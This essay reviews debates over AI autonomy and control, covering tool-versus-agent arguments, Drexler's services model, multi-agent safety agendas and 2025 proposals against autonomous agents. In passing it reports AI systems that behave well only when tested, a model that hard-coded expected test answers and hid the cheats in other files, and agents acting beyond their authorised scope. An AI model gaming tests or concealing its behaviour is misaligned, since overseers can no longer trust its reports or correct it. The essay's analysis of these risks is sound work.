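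Jordan would object to the amount of guessing, since he preferred prices to inferred preferences. Shneiderman would limit what a machine can do when its output is wrong. For example, the lockout on a morphine pump protects the patient even if the software miscalculates, as long as the lockout itself works.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalized this second answer in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and they argue that people can control AI systems without first aligning them. Companies can restrict a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and install automatic cut-offs. Their example is a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would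 shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

This is a good argument about faults that show up in small tasks, but some faults don't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander mentions an experimental program that learned to detect when it was being tested, behaved well during the tests, and returned to its faulty behaviour afterwards. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Users complained that it put these cheats in other files where they were harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary use did expose the fault. But it did so after the product had gone on sale, and this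 kind of control gets harder if more capable systems are also better at hiding what they do.

### Whether tools stay tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s that developers build even very powerful AI as a tool. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best meet some goal, but the tool displays the answer while the agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can choose another.

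In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern argued that AI systems wouldn't remain tools. The economic half of the argument is that customers want agents. Gwern wrote that a driver wants to arrive without having driven, not to get excellent advice about routes.

Speed adds to the pressure on employers to take people out of the loop, and this pressure grows as programs get faster. If a person accounts for half the time that each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace. Suppose a person and a program each need an hour. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later program needs only six minutes, the pair takes 66 minutes and the program alone takes six, so removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

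Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested, but still contributed a good deal. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. Since then, people's main role has been to prepare the openings.

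Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than one, and it can do better by choosing what to learn from. A program could learn little from a robot arm's random movements, because hardly any would produce a successful grip. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts will learn to grip. AlphaGo likewise began by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

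Gwern's claim about intelligence stretches the word "agent". AlphaGo chose its own practice games but could only propose moves in Go. A company could train a system by trial and error and then sell it as a tool that needs a person's approval for every action. The claim is therefore weak evidence that systems will come to operate without human intervention, and that prediction depends mostly on the economic claim.

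Tools may be hazardous even if they stay tools. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes someone telling a powerful tool to find the best plan within its owner's means. The tool is one of those means, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A commenter on the review of Russell's book argued that, during training, it is hard to tell a program that prints its best plan from one that prints whatever will convince the reader that it is the best plan. Heer's shared representations would help only users who could tell the difference.

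Companies have built agents, as Gwern expected. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. It also lists similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and says companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

The critics don't dispute the market pressure. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) wrote that promoting competition might not be enough to contain the costs of AI, and that governments might have to redirect research. He attributed those costs to how companies and governments develop and use AI, rather than to anything inherent in the technology. In the newspaper article that Alexander answered, as quoted by MIT News, he asked whether AI would displace and monitor people or be "steered toward complementing and augmenting human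 capabilities". Gwern and Acemoglu agree about where the market leads but differ on whether anyone can change its course, though Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents.

However, someone has to be able to make the choice. A trading firm that decided alone to have a person approve each trade would lose to its rivals, whereas a regulator could impose the rule on all of them. Aviation and medicine already have such regulators, but armed forces don't. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to shift from promising that people would always make the decision to discussing weapons that people could audit afterwards.

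Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will help keep AI under human control, because systems that nobody can control make too many expensive mistakes. They also expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, as factories did with electric motors. One software company adapted much faster, with its engineers doubling their output in under a year, but programming is an unusually easy place to start using AI.

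One reply to Acemoglu in a Boston Review forum raised the possibility that efforts to steer AI would fail. Acemoglu had compared steering AI to dealing with climate change, where governments try both to reduce emissions and to adapt to the warming they can't prevent, but for AI he proposed only the equivalent of reducing emissions. A policy of augmentation with no plan for autonomous systems has the same gap, which alignment research could help fill.

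### Whether it is too early to worry

Jordan thought the subject drew attention away from more useful work. Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us* quotes his complaint that the idea of a rival intelligence in silicon enthrals and frightens people and that "unfortunately, it distracts us". He dismissed the hope of a superhuman problem-solver in his remark about science fiction, but he didn't go on to ask what such a machine might do wrong.

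Acemoglu went further in his 2021 article. He named Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking among those who had warned about superintelligence, then argued that people should fear the AI that already existed. He described its effects on jobs, surveillance and democratic debate, and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that Acemoglu's conclusion didn't follow. He compared the argument to saying that because climate change is making hurricanes worse now, it can't cause famines in 2100. In his view, Acemoglu had shown at most that AI was already harmful, and had given no reason to think more powerful AI would be safe.

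Alexander also doubted that the present harms were as clear as Acemoglu claimed. Acemoglu's article cited a finding that firms which increase their use of AI by 1 per cent cut hiring by about 1 per cent. Alexander pointed out that Acemoglu's own paper found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. That was a fair criticism in 2021. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues later measured among young workers gives Acemoglu more support than he had then, though its cause is still disputed.

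Alexander thought work on each concern helped with the other. Methods for finding out how a program makes parole decisions may later show whether a more powerful one is concealing its aims. But he thought the concerns differed in kind. Electricity helps governments run prison camps because it makes everything more efficient, including evil, whereas a superintelligent machine would be a new sort of actor whose ethics people could only partly control.

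Alexander's readers argued for Acemoglu's conclusion better than Acemoglu had. One imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who saw gunpowder weapons improving and warned that they would one day destroy whole cities. The engineer would have been right, but a committee on gunpowder safety would have achieved nothing, because nobody yet knew about uranium or isotopes. Alexander replied that whether early worry is useful depends on the danger, and that the same engineer would have done well to worry about Ottoman cannons, which were close enough to prepare for.

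Other readers doubted that narrow programs would ever lead to general ones. Alexander replied that they were confusing a finished program with the method that produced it. A formula for parole decisions will never play chess, but the learning method that mastered Go also mastered chess and shogi. He expected such methods to become steadily more general, and developments since then have supported him.

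He found it harder to disagree with a reader who thought that fixing current problems would teach people how to fix future ones. He accepted most of this, but wanted researchers to create small versions of future problems in the laboratory and practise on them before the real ones arrived. Some precautions also take less work if people take them early. If programmers in 1970 had stored years with four digits, their successors would have had much less to fix in 1999.

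How much effort the alignment problem deserves depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then gave a 25 per cent chance of a global catastrophe during the century and a 23 per cent chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Together, these imply about a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe involving AI. Someone who accepts that figure can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want many people working to prevent it.

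Narayanan and Kapoor reject this style of reasoning. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than adopt drastic policies against one. Separating speculative risks from known ones is more useful for deciding what to ban than for deciding what to study, since only further research can show whether a speculative risk is real.

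The charge that work on distant AI risks distracts from present problems is partly a factual claim, and neither side measured the effect. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought it a waste for clever and wealthy people to work on a distant possibility when AI was already causing large problems. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander applied the economic distinction between complements and substitutes to worries about different causes. He wrote that concern about police brutality probably increases concern about police who fabricate evidence, while some other pairs of causes compete. He admitted that it is hard to tell whether a given pair is complementary or competing.

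Acemoglu has since spoken more favorably of AI's abilities. He told Fortune (2026) that people must have their heads in the sand to think AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. He praised its progress in coding and mathematical proof, but he refused to assume that everything would work out and still worried about jobs.

Russell's case never depended on general-purpose AI arriving soon. In 2022 he thought that language systems were still "brittle and often parrot-like" and that general-purpose AI needed several more breakthroughs. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who had guessed in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years. Given that uncertainty, when to start on alignment depends on how long the work will take, and Russell's list of open problems suggests that it will take a long time. He also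 didn't think that solving them would be enough, because people might hand over so much to perfectly obedient machines that they forgot how to run their own civilisation. Bainbridge had described a similar danger for plant operators.

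## Safety research that took up parts of the critique

Siddarth and colleagues thanked Andrew Critch, Allan Dafoe and Tantum Collins, among others, for comments on "How AI Fails Us". Critch had co-written a research agenda on AI and human extinction in June 2020, and Dafoe and Collins had helped write one on cooperation that December. The acknowledgment shows that critics of autonomy and researchers worried about AI catastrophes were in contact by 2021, but not that Critch, Dafoe or Collins agreed with the essay. Because the two agendas appeared 18 and 12 months before the essay, the comments can't explain the similarities between them and could only have influenced the critics.

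The similarities are real, though. Several safety researchers had come to doubt that a single agent was the right thing to study, mostly for their own reasons.

### Drexler's services

Studies of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had typically assumed a single agent that chooses actions to maximise its utility. K. Eric Drexler questioned this assumption most directly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that it came from an idealised model of human decision makers and had little to do with how people develop AI.

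Developers build AI systems through research and development, and the systems then perform tasks, which Drexler calls services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it, and better AI speeds up the next round of improvements. Drexler expected this to lead towards comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of systems that together can do almost any task. If no existing service does what a customer wants, another service develops one that does. The collection is generally intelligent even if no single system in it is. CAIS still includes agents, but Drexler said in a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, that they "are not central, they are products".

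One of Drexler's examples is translation. A program might know a great deal about law, medicine and history and use that knowledge to choose better words, but its task would still start with a text in one language and end with a text in another. It could translate far better than any human without aiming to influence what readers do next. Drexler therefore thought developers could limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

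Jordan's intelligent infrastructure (II), his web of computation, data and physical things, also places intelligence in a whole system instead of a single machine. The two proposals differ in other ways:

| | Jordan's II | Drexler's CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A network of people, devices and institutions | A service that performs a task, and the process that develops new services |
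| Place of people | They supply data, use the results and bargain with one another | They choose goals, guide development and monitor the results |
| What could go wrong | Conclusions used where they don't hold, and incentives that discourage people from taking part | Misuse, addictive products, and services that act together like an agent or help someone build a dangerous one |

Drexler described his framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in the slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). Jordan, by contrast, was mainly calling for something that did not yet exist. He also ridiculed the idea of building an artificial chemist to design chemical factories. Drexler expected machines to take over much of the chemist's work, but task by task, with separate services for searching the literature, proposing molecules and planning the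 plant. A chemist who loses her job to a dozen services is no better off than one who loses it to a single machine, so Drexler's model doesn't answer Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power.

Drexler's services model resembles the ideas in Jordan's 2018 essay but doesn't seem to have been influenced by them. Drexler's abstract presents the model as a correction to earlier work on superintelligence and doesn't mention Jordan, and he was already giving talks about the model in 2018.

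### Joining services into an agent

A blogger who had discussed the model with Drexler several times wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important, but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. The main objection to the model is that someone may join the services together. Suppose a company has one service that plans, one that writes programs and one that buys things within a budget. A short program could send each step of a plan to the right service, return the result to the planner and request the next step, until the company's goal is met. Each service would do only its bounded task, but together they would pursue a goal without human intervention. Companies now build many AI agents in roughly this way, by running a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions it proposes.

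Drexler anticipated the objection and replied that a system of many agents is not equivalent to a single agent, even if every part of it is rational. Voting is one way to see why. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C:

| Service | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Budget | C | A | B |

A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, so the system as a whole isn't maximising any utility function. But if the company gives the planning service the final say, the system will do what that service prefers. The reply shows that joined services need not behave like one agent, although they can.

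Drexler also argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile, so developers can use some systems to check others. This argument is stronger when the systems differ more from one another. Suppose each of five checkers has a 20 per cent chance of approving a harmful plan. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve it about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all five will approve it 20 per cent of the time.

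He admitted that his approach would reduce the problem of controlling agents without solving it, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study. He expected that any dangerous agents would emerge in a world that already had very capable services, which people could use for defence. This defence depends on the services arriving first. Language models have made that order less clear, because a single model can now translate, program and plan, and a company can turn it into an agent soon after training it.

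### Many people and many machines

Whereas Drexler divided the machine into parts, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, objected to studying one machine and one person at a time. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Russell developed his theory of assistance, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They examined 29 areas of research for their potential to reduce the risk of human extinction, and sorted them by how many people delegate tasks and how many AI systems receive them. These examples illustrate the four cases:

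| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | A patient and her pain-relief device | A company and its fleet of agents |
| **Many people or institutions** | A medical network that serves rival hospitals | Drivers whose assistants bid for space on a road |

Critch and Krueger found that most technical work on catastrophic risks dealt with one person delegating to one AI system. They expected this situation not to last, because once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reasons to sell copies, and rivals to build their own systems.

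People might be able to manage the effects of interacting algorithms through ordinary diplomacy. In 1987, for example, countries signed a treaty to ban certain chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered that they damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger contrasted this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices plunged. Shneiderman had pointed out that market managers can often repair the damage from such a crash, but Critch and Krueger worried that surprises would be much bigger once algorithms interacted in more areas of life. They thought it wise to prepare technical solutions in advance.

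"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) avoided defining AI systems as agents. It focused on whether a technology could transform the Earth at least as much as people have, in a way that people couldn't stop. It compared such a technology to a virus, which can kill its host without being more intelligent than the host. The paper also treated humans as "the primary seat of agency" and examined how well people can understand, instruct and control a system, partly to keep attention on who is responsible for it. Shneiderman had made much the same argument about responsibility, but the paper doesn't cite him, Jordan or Drexler.

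Critch and Krueger cite two works that Brynjolfsson co-wrote in 2014, both in a list of writings on whether automation could cause an unemployment crisis. This is direct evidence that safety researchers drew on one of the critics, though only on his earlier work, since "The Turing Trap" came out a year and a half later. Critch and Krueger also took the argument further than he would. In their scenario, automated corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and forestry, until they can trade with one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. In the Turing Trap, the owners of the machines keep the power that workers lose, but in this scenario the owners lose it too, so nobody has the leverage to stop the corporations from polluting the air or using up resources that people need to live.

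As a remedy, they propose research on "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. They illustrate the problem with Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. To keep up with her competitors in Google's rankings, she lets a specialist firm design the layout, then choose the headlines and finally write the posts. Each step makes sense for her, but by the end she no longer writes her own blog.

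The earlier wage example has the same instability. The employer earned more with the machine that replaced the worker, so keeping the worker and the augmenting machine is not an equilibrium if both machines are available. Critch and Krueger suggested testing such cases with a program that predicts how a person would act, then checking whether anyone would gain by replacing it with another program. They acknowledged that the same research might help someone build groups of machines that work well together but badly with people.

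### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) called for research on how groups of people and machines can find arrangements that benefit all their members. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe was at Oxford. They wrote that much AI research had tried to make individual agents and algorithms more intelligent, and that it was time to work on "social intelligence" as well, which they defined as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively.

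They had some evidence that AI research focused too much on contests. Using keywords as a rough guide, they sorted papers about several interacting agents by whether the agents' interests agreed, partly agreed or conflicted completely. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited this work, about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations were to studies of complete conflict, such as chess and Go, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. Yet complete conflict is rare both in daily life and in theory. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, the great majority leave some room for cooperation.

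Dafoe and colleagues gave the example of a driver who blocks traffic while she waits for a parked car to leave. She would let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. If she is holding up three cars for 4 minutes each, letting them pass would save 12 minutes in total, but she would gain nothing and might lose the space. A promise that everyone could trust would solve the problem, but making one driver cleverer would not help unless the drivers could also make such promises.

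Some of the questions Dafoe and colleagues raised are very close to Jordan's. They asked what congestion charge would be best for people's welfare, and whether a navigation app could improve on uncoordinated driving while giving every driver a reason to take part. They also distinguished designing a helpful machine for one person from planning better infrastructure or rules for a whole population. Jordan had used roads and navigation apps to make the same case for economics the year before. However, they don't mention him or Shneiderman in their history of the field, which begins with research on interacting programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Both they and Jordan drew on economists' work on incentives, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

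Dafoe and his colleagues cited ARCHES as a recent agenda from the safety community that partly emphasised cooperation. Their programme also has a link to the augmentation tradition. Eric Horvitz, who co-authored the 2021 *Nature* article presenting it, had worked out in 1999 when a calendar assistant should interrupt its user. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites both that article and a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation on the risks of interacting AI systems, so work on the programme continued after its first papers.

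Cooperative AI does not reject autonomy, however. One of its central goals is to build machine agents that cooperate well, and Dafoe and colleagues expected machines to take over more of the bargaining from people, for example when self-driving cars coordinate with one another. They left alignment largely to others and took each agent's preferences as given. This is a serious limitation if an assistant has misunderstood its owner, because it may then negotiate skilfully for something the owner does not want. They also warned that cooperation can hurt outsiders. Drivers, for example, pay more when companies' pricing agents cooperate to keep tolls high.

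### The 2025 case against autonomous agents

By 2025 companies were selling agents, and some researchers argued that developers should not build the most autonomous kinds. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. They wanted society to benefit from AI without risking loss of control over it, and cited earlier warnings by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark about building superhuman agents before anyone knows how to control them.

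The proposal includes ways to stop agency from creeping in, since even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers. Suppose such a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and its trainers score it by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means failure and 0 means survival. The bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the forecast is 5 per cent. A forecast of 99 per cent would start a panic and make the chance 99 per cent. An accurate forecast of probability *p* has an average error of

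*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. Training would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, although nobody wanted that and the system never did anything except answer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it does not depend on interactions with the real world, and restricting the system to counterfactual questions. In this case the trainers could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The alarming answer would then have an average error of about 0.93, so training would not favor it. This removes one way the system could influence events, but people will still act on its answers, and someone could connect it to software that carries out its plans. Gwern's prediction that tools become agents applies to this system as much as to Drexler's services.

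One of the three uses Bengio and colleagues propose is helping to build superintelligent AI more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Even this cautious proposal includes a version of Jordan's artificial chemist, though it would advise people instead of acting as an agent.

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues objected to autonomy more broadly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that risks to people grow as users give up more control to a system. This argument is compatible with Shneiderman's rejection of a single line from human control to automation. A lift is highly automated, but its passengers give up little control that matters to them, so it would not be especially risky on either view. Mitchell's argument applies to systems in the bottom-right quadrant of Shneiderman's chart, where automation is high and human control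 is low.

Their references include work on autonomous weapons and a 1994 industry report that called intelligent agents "the new revolution in software". In July 2025, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* took the same position and cited research on weapons, liability and labour markets. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and the laboratories paused some of their work.

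Bengio and Mitchell were mainly worried about harm from systems that people don't control. Shneiderman came closest to this in his discussion of the 737 MAX, but he also thought that designs with more human control would work better. Jordan's main complaint was that imitating people would not produce the systems society needs. Brynjolfsson, like Siddarth and colleagues, worried about work and power. These concerns can lead to opposite judgments of the same system. A perfectly obedient system that did every job would satisfy someone who feared only loss of control, but it would be an extreme case of the Turing Trap. A Scientist AI might put many researchers out of work without acting as an agent, and its owner could charge any price for its answers.

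Measures against losing control of AI may also concentrate power. To stop careless or malicious people from modifying dangerous systems, Critch and Krueger suggested hiding the code and closely monitoring and often restricting access to the hardware needed to reverse-engineer it. They also wanted people with different political and ethical views to share in overseeing powerful AI, which fits the views of Siddarth and colleagues much better. But whoever controls access to the code and hardware would have the kind of power that "How AI Fails Us" warned against.
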